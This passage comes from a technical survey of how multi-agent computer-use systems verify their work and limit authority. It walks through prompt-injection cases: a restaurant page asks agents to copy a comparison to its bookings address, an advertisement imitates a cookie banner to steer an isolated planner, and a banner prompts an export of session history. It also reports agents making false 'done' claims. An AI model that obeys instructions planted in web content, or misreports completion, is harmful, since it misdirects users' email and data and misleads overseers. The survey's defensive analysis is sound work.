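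The paper compares three verifiers. WebVoyager's evaluator reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a few relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The paper's own Universal Verifier uses the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. It first writes success criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's actions can't influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

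| Verifier and model | Failures accepted, Microsoft set | Successes rejected, Microsoft set | Failures accepted, Browserbase set | Successes rejected, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

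Giving the older verifiers a stronger model mostly made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. On the Microsoft set, WebJudge's overall agreement with people fell. The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures with the same model, so Rosset and colleagues credit its design for the difference. The 1% figure is probably too low, because the designer refined the verifier by repeatedly testing it on the Microsoft set. The 8% figure from the Browserbase set is a fairer estimate.

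Even a false positive rate of 8% can make many acceptances wrong when most runs fail. The reported scores imply that only about one in six runs in the Browserbase set succeeded. When the Universal Verifier accepted a run, it was right only about 60% of the time, and WebVoyager with GPT-4o was right just over 20% of the time.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The Universal Verifier agreed with the Browserbase annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. When the annotators read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the annotators had missed these failures, though some annotators may have deferred to the verifier's detailed explanation.

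Other verifiers did better on other tasks. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge for agents that use both the screen and the command line. Three annotators checked its verdicts in 16 applications. They found 475 full successes and five partial ones among 480 runs it had accepted, and 25 successes among 480 it had rejected. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that its verifier agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. These results are hard to compare because they depend on how often the agents succeeded and how strictly the annotators judged.

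A script that inspects the final state can be more reliable when it accepts a result than when it rejects one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts passed in its experiments and found no wrong passes. But two annotators agreed that the scripts had rejected 34 successful runs. In one of these runs, the agent had added a column in position D, and the script looked only at column C.

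Nobody writes such a script for an ordinary user's request, but a verifier can use the same method. In the restaurant task, it could run a few lines of code to confirm that the saved file has ten different names and no empty cells. It would still need another way to check that the phone numbers are right.

### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

The second verifier in the calculation raised trust to 93% only because its errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how realistic that is for language models. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

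$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is their average correlation, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

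If the two verifiers in the earlier calculation had this correlation on both successes and failures, acceptance by both would raise trust to 88%, about halfway between the 82% from one verifier and the 93% from two independent ones.

In Kohli's data, using a verifier from another company barely helped. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

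*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, which together were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors, although on one dataset models from the same family shared noticeably more errors.

Both studies used short texts, and many of Kohli's items are ambiguous even to people. Ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. But no one appears to have published a measurement of shared errors among verifiers of computer use, whether they run on one model or several, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

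Verifiers of computer use can also make the same mistake because they often read the same screenshot. If a wrong phone number has scrolled out of view, neither Claude nor Gemini can find it in that screenshot. Giving the second verifier different evidence therefore seems more useful than using a different brand of model. For example, one verifier could read the screen while the other opens the saved file.

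In Dong and colleagues' own audit, GPT-5.5 and a Claude model disagreed about the verdict or its cause in 74 of 150 runs, and people reviewed all 74. People also reviewed 30 of the runs on which the models agreed, because two models can make the same mistake.

### Choosing among several runs

Agent S3 uses a verifier differently. It attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and a module called Behavior Judge picks the best run. Behavior Judge works in two stages because a hundred screenshots from each of ten runs would be too much to compare directly.

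In the first stage, a model receives each action with the screenshots from before and after it, and describes what the action changed. For a click, the software marks the target on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of the same spot to the second. It takes the second screenshot three seconds later so that slow changes can appear. If the agent clicked Save and a format dialogue opened, the description should mention the dialogue, whatever the agent believed. The descriptions of all the steps, with the first and last screenshots, form a short factual history of the run.

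In the second stage, a model reads the histories of all the runs together, cites the differences between them and chooses one. With ten runs per task, this raised GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld from 62.6% to 69.9%. For the smaller GPT-5 Mini, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing:

| How the system chose among ten GPT-5 Mini runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No choice (average of single runs) | 49.8% |
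| WebJudge scores each run separately | 50.4% |
| Judge compares short summaries | 55.0% |
| Judge compares screenshots | 56.0% |
| Judge compares captions of single screenshots | 56.8% |
| Judge compares before-and-after accounts | 60.2% |

Scoring the runs separately gained almost nothing, probably in part because WebJudge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and the system broke ties at random. Comparing runs side by side contributed more of the gain than the form of the accounts did, though the accounts added another 3.4 points over captions. Checking was also cheap, at $0.03 to choose among ten finished histories, compared with an average of $0.72 for one run with GPT-5.

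The judge could make a difference on the 159 tasks where GPT-5 had at least one successful run and one failed run. It chose correctly on 78.4% of them, according to OSWorld's scripts. The researchers then reviewed the 35 apparent mistakes and concluded that most of the chosen runs had succeeded, which raised the figure to 92.8%. They reviewed only the choices that the scripts had rejected, so the review could only raise the figure. But this should not have distorted the result much if the scripts rarely pass a failed run, as *Agentic Reward Modeling* suggests.

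Twelve mistakes remained. In eight, the model misread the screen, so its written account was wrong. In one case it missed the minus sign in front of a number. Enlarging the image does little to prevent such errors. The other four were the failed handoffs between code and the screen. A worker that overwrote the coding module's changes left a long account full of visible actions, and the judge preferred it to the very short account of a run in which the coding module had done everything in one step. A manager that reads workers' reports could easily make the same mistake, because a detailed report looks better supported than a brief one even when the details describe damage.

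The run chosen as the best of ten can still be wrong, because the judge picks one even if every run fails. In a test with four GPT-5 runs per task, all four failed on about a quarter of the tasks. The manager would still need a separate check that the chosen result is correct before relying on it.

### A check on every "done"

VLAA-GUI, an agent with a manager and several helper modules, has a built-in check of this kind that the manager can't skip. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) call it the Completeness-Aware Planner, though it works as a verifier.

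At the start, the manager turns the request into one to three criteria that it can check on the screen. For the restaurant task, one criterion might be that the drafts folder contains a message to Ana with restaurants.xlsx attached. The manager reviews the criteria at every step and may call the task done only when all of them hold. A separate judge then reads the original request, the current screenshot and the recent history. Its instructions are to demand direct evidence for every requirement, to look for visible confirmation of actions such as saving or sending, and to reject when in doubt. If it rejects, it lists the missing evidence and the manager continues the task.

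In one published run, the task was to make a barely visible slide number red. The manager changed one master slide and declared the task done. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The manager looked up instructions, found and changed a second master slide, and again declared the task done. The judge rejected it again because the file was still unsaved, and accepted only after the manager saved it.

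Han and colleagues ran the system on OSWorld with and without this check:

| Model | Step limit | Change in success rate with the check | False "done" reports, without → with | Share of "done" reports that were true, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | +2.5 points | 73 → 63 | 74.7% → 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | +2.6 points | 98 → 86 | 70.9% → 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | +2.9 points | 105 → 91 | 69.6% → 73.5% |
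| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | −11.3 points | 63 → 28 | 75.5% → 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | −2.9 points | 97 → 72 | 70.6% → 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | +1.4 points | 102 → 100 | 69.8% → 70.3% |

The last column shows trust as defined above, and the check raised it in every row. But the check did not always increase the number of completed tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash and 15 steps, the figures imply that it removed 35 false "done" reports and about 44 true ones. The judge may have rejected finished work, or the manager may have run out of steps while gathering the evidence the judge would require. Han and colleagues emphasise the second explanation and don't count wrongly rejected tasks, so the size of each effect is unknown. The check also adds work. On a subset of 60 tasks with a limit of 100 steps, adding it to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8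 to 27.3, and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89.

The gains on OSWorld could be partly due to chance, since 2.9 points is about ten tasks. The check made a larger difference on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 60.4% of tasks with the check and 51.3% without it.

With Sonnet 4.6 and 100 steps, 91 tasks ended in a false "done" that both the manager and the judge had approved, even though the judge had such strict instructions. Some of these may be correct work that OSWorld's scripts rejected. Others probably had mistakes that weren't visible on the screen, such as wrong contents in a saved file. The judge also runs on the same model as the manager, so shared errors could explain some of these approvals, but Han and colleagues did not test a judge on a different model.

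### Whether a verifier should send work back

VLAA-GUI's judge can make the manager continue. Whether this power helps depends on how often the workers are already right. Suppose the workers succeed 60% of the time and the verifier from the first calculation checks 100 of their results. It rejects 28 bad results and 6 good ones. If revision spoils half of the rejected good results, the system loses three, so sending work back helps if revision repairs more than three of the 28 bad ones. If the workers succeed 95% of the time, the same verifier rejects 9.5 good results and 3.5 bad ones per hundred. Spoiling half of those good results would lose 4.75, more than the 3.5 gained by repairing every bad one.

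Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested this power directly in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, though on report writing rather than computer use. Teams of five modules (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models, tools and data each wrote a report on every laptop. The manager in one team could reject work and require a revision up to twice per report, while the manager in the other could only comment.

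A panel of five models rated the reports from the team without this power slightly higher for clarity and for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5). The team with the power used 51.5% more tokens. Its first drafts matched the other team's in length, vocabulary and caution, so the measured differences in the text arose during revision. The writer typically kept about 88% of the old draft and softened its claims with words such as "may" and "could" rather than reconsidering its analysis.

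The loss of quality is less certain than the change in the text. The result for clarity is no longer statistically significant if any one of three judges is left out. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the team without the power in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to even. Agachan and colleagues also found that clarity fell with each extra revision, but the manager chose which drafts to send back and may have chosen the weaker ones.

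They recommend that a manager send work back only when a check finds a specific problem, such as a false claim or a missing section. Their experiment did not compare this rule with any other. There was also little to correct in the checkable part of their task, since 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed specification correctly. Still, the rule suits computer use. A worker told "the file is unsaved" can confirm the problem and fix it, but telling it "the sheet could be better" mostly leads it to change things.

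It also helps to distinguish poor work from work blocked by something outside the agent. The Universal Verifier scores how well the agent carried out the task separately from whether the user's goal was met. If a restaurant's site requires a login, a worker can score well on execution and still fail to meet the goal. Returning the subtask to the same worker would then be pointless, and the manager should look for another source or ask the user.

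On a computer, a wrong rejection can also do more damage than a few cautious words in a report. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the email. The worker sends it, but the verifier reads a screenshot taken before the Sent folder updated and reports that the message is missing. A worker told to try again may send Ana a second copy. After a rejection, the worker should therefore be told to look again first, and to repeat the action only if the new evidence confirms that it failed.

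## Which modules may act on what they read

In the restaurant task, the web worker can open any page but can't send email, while the mail worker can email anyone in the user's name. Trusting a module in this sense means giving it authority, which is permission to act on files, accounts and other software. What is on a restaurant's page may be a bad reason to act, even when the web worker reports it accurately.

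Suppose one restaurant's page includes a line asking AI agents to send a copy of any comparison to its bookings address. The web worker includes the line as a note in its report to the manager, and the manager adds the address to its instruction for the mail worker. The mail worker follows this as an ordinary instruction from the manager. Neither the restaurant nor the web worker has any authority over the user's email, but the restaurant's text has reached a module that does, and nothing in the instruction distinguishes the restaurant's request from the user's. An attack that places instructions in content an agent will read is called prompt injection.

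### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a nearly true incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

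The damage required both the user's file name and the compiler's permission. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority it was using for which file. The mail worker is in a similar position, because its permission to send comes from the user but the address may come from a web page.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one on, and knowing the file's name is no longer enough to make the compiler write to it.

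In the restaurant task, the manager could give the mail worker a capability to save one draft to Ana with one attachment, instead of access to the whole mailbox. The bookings address would then have no effect. But capabilities help less when a module needs several. The compiler's code always used the user's file for debugging output. A language model, however, reads instructions and data as one text, so it may use a capability for the wrong purpose. If the mail worker can write to both Ana and a supplier, a web page might lead it to send Ana's sheet to the supplier.

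### A planner that never sees the screen

Another solution is to keep untrusted content away from the module that decides what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL, an earlier design of this kind for agents with text-based tools, to computer use. The planner works from the user's request and never sees the screen. A separate perception model reads the screen but can't change the plan.

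The planner writes the whole plan as a program before the agent has looked at anything. Because it doesn't know what will be on the screen, it includes branches for situations that might come up. Ordinary software then runs the program, usually in this pattern:

1. The perception model describes the screen.
2. A language model with a fixed prompt compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers yes or no.
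3. The software takes the branch for that answer and performs the click or typing in it. The perception model supplies any screen position the step needs.

For each restaurant, the plan might have one branch for a site that opens normally, one for a site that shows a cookie banner, and one that tries a map listing if the site blocks access.

Such plans average 213 lines, 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark with text-based tools. About half of a plan's steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt.

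### What isolation guarantees

The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means only the planner determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. If the plan has no step that sends email, no web page can add one. The user can also inspect the full plan before it starts.

The design doesn't guarantee that the perception model's answers are true. A deceptive page can make the model return a false answer or a wrong position and so steer the agent into a branch the attacker prefers. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement may imitate a cookie banner. The agent clicks the advertisement because its plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, and it lands on the attacker's site.

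One of the tested defences compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and the other asked a second model to check the answer. Each could stop some attacks, but neither was reliable, and broader checks also flagged harmless pages. The original CaMeL set rules for which data could go to which tool. Such rules are hard to apply to clicks because a click at a given position could do almost anything, whereas a tool call like "send email" has a clear meaning.

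The harm a false answer can do depends on the plan. No web page can change Ana's address if the planner copies it from the user's request, but if the plan includes looking it up on a website, whoever controls that page can choose the recipient. The guarantee also no longer holds if text from the screen reaches the planner by another route. A manager that reads its workers' reports, as in MACU, would not have this protection even if it never received a screenshot.

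### How many tasks the isolated agent still completes

Foerster and colleagues report that their agent retains up to 57% of the performance of larger closed models on OSWorld. For this figure, a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. The results below are for three sets of tasks, which seem to be those that each model had completed without isolation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 139 of the 369 tasks (37.7%). Subtracting the 30 that count as successes by default on OSWorld leaves 109, the size of the model's set.

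| Model reading the screen | Tasks in its set | Completed in one attempt | Completed in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

With a single attempt, the isolated agent therefore completed only 31 of Claude's 109 tasks. To reach 57%, it would need a reliable way to pick the successful attempt. A judge like Agent S3's reads screenshots, so a deceptive page could mislead it too. Making five attempts is also risky if the task is to send an email.

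The reported gain of up to 19% for small models has a similar weakness. UI-TARS alone completed 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks in one attempt, while the isolated version completed 29.0% in three attempts. With one attempt, the isolated version would have completed about 22%. It also had a much larger model as its planner, so the one-attempt comparison probably understates how much isolation lowers the completion rate.

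The loss may shrink as planners improve. On the set of 60 tasks, the three models in the table scored within 3.3 points of one another over five attempts, so the choice of perception model made little difference. The planner mattered more. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the runner-up, Grok-4, completed 10. But the loss with current models is hard to estimate. The runs without isolation had a limit of 15 steps. Claude's published score with 50 steps was 58.1%, and several newer models score above 80%.

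### Fixed plans and replanning

Isolation prevents on-screen content from changing the plan, but MACU performed much better when its manager could revise the plan after new observations. In the run where Times New Roman was missing, a fixed plan would have needed a branch for a missing font from the start.

Calling the planner more often doesn't solve this if the planner still doesn't receive the results. Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a design that calls the planner before every action but hides tool results from it. On the set of 60 tasks, Fides completed 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the fixed plan. They reported a token overhead of 29.6 times the unprotected agent's use for Fides and 1.88 times for the fixed plan. Sixty tasks are too few to rank the two designs, but there is no sign that replanning helped when the planner received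 so little new information between steps.

A fixed plan works best when the screen supplies values but not steps. A restaurant's page determines which phone number goes in the cell, but the agent takes the same steps whatever the number is. If the user says "follow the instructions in this document", however, a planner that can't read the document can't write the steps. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of isolated planners. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 falls in between. The planner could include a step to check for new email and update the amounts, but it couldn't include steps for changes it didn't predict.

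It also helps if the planner can predict the starting state. OSWorld includes vague requests such as "Increase font here", which make little sense without seeing the screen. The results by program are roughly consistent with this. In Claude's set, the isolated agent completed 11 of 12 tasks in the code editor VS Code and 7 of 8 in the mail program Thunderbird over five attempts, but only 7 of 17 with presentations and 4 of 13 with spreadsheets. This may be because menus and settings are much the same on every computer, while edits to a spreadsheet often depend on its contents, but the task counts are small. Longer tasks are probably harder because every extra step brings more situations to plan for.

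A compromise would be to let the manager revise the steps but not the permissions. The software would set the permissions from the user's request before the agent read anything else. For example, a restaurant's page could still lead the manager to add a step that emails the bookings address, but no worker would have permission to carry it out.

### Passing authority to a delegate

This compromise works only if modules can't gain authority when they hand work to one another. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, propose rules for this. When module $i$ delegates to module $j$, the delegate's limits are

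$$T_{i\to j}=T_i\cap T_j \qquad \Theta_{i\to j}=\Theta_i\cap\Theta_j$$

$$B_{i\to j}=\min(B_i,B_j) \qquad H_{i\to j}(a)=H_i(a)\lor H_j(a)$$

The delegate may use a tool ($T$) or stored data and memory ($\Theta$) only if both modules have permission to use it. Its budget $B$ is the smaller of what the delegator has left and the delegate's own limit. An action $a$ needs a person's approval if either module's rules require it ($H$). Delegating along a chain of modules can therefore never add permissions or remove an approval requirement.

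These rules could have prevented the failure with Ana's email. If "draft, do not send" removes the permission to send at the start of the task, no later module can regain it. Even if a summary omits the instruction, the manager writes "complete the email" and the worker clicks Send, the software will block the action. However, some part of the system has to translate the user's sentence into the correct permission.

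Parallel workers need a further rule, because a manager with $100 left could give each of four workers a $100 limit without breaking the formula, and together they could spend $400. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require that the amounts a module keeps and hands out add up to no more than it has left.

The tool rule would not work for MACU if taken literally. Its manager can't click or type, so the intersection would be empty and the workers could do nothing. A designer would have to separate permission to assign an action from permission to perform it, and apply the rule to the permission to assign.

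The guarantees also depend on correct information. If the system labels a confidential document as public, the rules may let the wrong module read it. In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks.

### Permissions that depend on the request

If the user does want the email sent, the mail worker needs permission to send, and the delegation rules can't tell a proper message from an improper one. Asking the user to confirm every risky action is a common answer, but people who get too many such questions start approving them without reading. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, instead make permissions depend on what the user asked for. Their system, CSAgent, has different rules for the same function depending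 on the user's intent. Their rules for deleting a file include these:

| What the user wants | When the agent may delete a file |
|---|---|
| Remove a particular file | The request mentions the file explicitly, and the system doesn't need it |
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Tidy up duplicates and old versions | The file is a confirmed duplicate or outdated, and there is a recent backup before any mass deletion |

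Developers prepare the rules in advance, with help from a language model. When the user makes a request, another model identifies the intent while the agent starts work. Before each action, the software checks the matching rules. If a rule isn't met, the software asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what is wrong.

CSAgent can also apply these rules to clicks, which have no clear meaning on their own. It finds the button at the position the agent wants to click, then looks up the function that the button triggers. This requires analysing the app's source code beforehand, which Gong and colleagues did for Android apps. They also assume that the app is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a file manager but not for an unknown web page, where a button's function may not match its label.

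In tests with agents that use commands, software interfaces and screens, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. It increased response time by 6.83% on average and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%. Its main weakness is that it relies on language models to write the rules and identify intent. When Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same function several times, the similarity between versions was only about 0.76, where 1 means identical. Writing the rules in advance at least lets developers review them and give every user the same ones.

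### Deleting a file by screen and by shell

Suppose the user asks the agent to delete last year's list, restaurants_2025.xlsx. On the screen, a worker can select the file and press Delete, which usually moves it to the trash, where the user can recover it. In a shell, `rm restaurants_2025.xlsx` normally deletes the file for good, and `rm restaurants*` would also delete the new list. Approval to press Delete therefore should not cover either command.

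*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to enforce this. The software translates the worker's request into a standard description, including the operation, the file and the purpose. It then checks this description against the policy, which could contain rules like CSAgent's. Two requests with the same effect get the same answer, whichever interface the worker uses.

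If the answer is yes, the software issues a ticket for that task, interface, file and version of the file. Just before the deletion, it translates the request again and checks that everything still matches the ticket. The ticket works only once, and the storage system returns a receipt afterwards. In the example, this gives the following results:

| What happens after approval to delete on the screen | Result |
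|---|---|
| The worker deletes the file on the screen | The deletion goes ahead |
| The file manager freezes, and the worker tries the same ticket in the shell | The software cancels the ticket and deletes nothing, and the worker must request a new one for the shell |
| A colleague saves a new version of the file first | The software refuses, because the file has changed |
| The deletion may have happened, but no valid receipt arrives | The software reports that the outcome is uncertain, and the agent must check before trying again |
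| The deletion succeeded, but the worker gets a shell ticket for the same request | The software refuses, because this request has already been carried out |

The last two rules would also stop a worker from sending Ana an email again just because the first copy hadn't yet appeared in the Sent folder.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 1,732 scenarios covering 12 kinds of operation and five types of interface. A version with the same policy for every interface, but without checks on the route, current state and earlier actions, handled 1,440 scenarios correctly (83.1%). It missed all 96 switches between interfaces, all 96 changes of state, and all 100 cases in which separate actions were harmful in combination, such as reading a confidential document and then sending its contents to an outsider. The full protocol handled every scenario correctly. But Zhu and Wang designed the scenarios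 to test these checks and used a simulated environment instead of a live agent, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

The protocol is also much easier to apply to a delete button than to an open shell. Its guarantee depends on a complete list of the ways to delete a file, but in a shell a worker can use `rm`, write a short script or overwrite the file with an empty one. Zhu and Wang's test version accepts only requests already in a structured form, so it doesn't have to work out what `restaurants*` refers to. A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by replacing the open shell with a command that deletes one named file. Chen and colleagues recommend such narrow actions for high-impact operations.

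### Three kinds of security failure

Chen and colleagues sort security failures into three categories. In their example, a user asks an agent to download one invoice, but the agent exports far more data. The web page has a malicious banner with a request for the full session history, the agent has broad permission to upload files, and no one has to approve the upload.

| Category | How the export happens | Suggested controls |
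|---|---|---|
| Objective corruption | The banner's instruction becomes the agent's goal | Keep sources separate, vet tools and check what goes into memory |
| Environmental misbinding | The agent still aims to download the invoice, but the broad permission and missing approval let an unsafe export through | Limit permissions and check actions as they happen |
| Scope overreach | Without clear steering from outside, the agent interprets the task too broadly and exports extra files | Set limits on the task, ask for confirmation and collect less data |

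To classify a failure, the analyst first asks whether an attacker's content became the agent's goal. If not, the analyst asks whether the goal stayed the same but the screen, the timing or the permissions changed the result. If neither happened, the failure is scope overreach. Some incidents fit more than one category.

The first question is hard to answer from the agent's behaviour. In the restaurant task, the manager may have added the bookings address because it was following a request on the page, or because it inferred that restaurants would like to see the comparison. The email would be the same either way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better records of where content came from.

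With such records, each piece of text would keep a source label as it passed between modules. The trace would show that the bookings address was not in the user's request, first appeared on the restaurant's page, and reached the manager through the web worker's report. Without the labels, a developer might find only that the manager had added a recipient, and attribute the failure to the manager alone. The labels would also help the developer choose a repair, such as preventing addresses found on web pages from becoming recipients.

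A label doesn't show whether the page's request caused the manager to use the address, so the developer would still need to rerun the task with the request removed but the address left on the page. Objective corruption is the likely category if the manager stops adding the address, while scope overreach is more likely if it continues.

Labels are harder to maintain when a model summarises. If the web worker condenses ten pages into a paragraph, any sentence in it may draw on any of the pages, so the software has to treat the whole paragraph as untrusted. If the manager then writes its next instructions from that paragraph, they become untrusted too, and soon almost everything in the run has the same label. It would help if the web worker returned each name, address, phone number and set of opening hours in a separate field, because the software could then copy these values into the sheet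 without the manager reading them.
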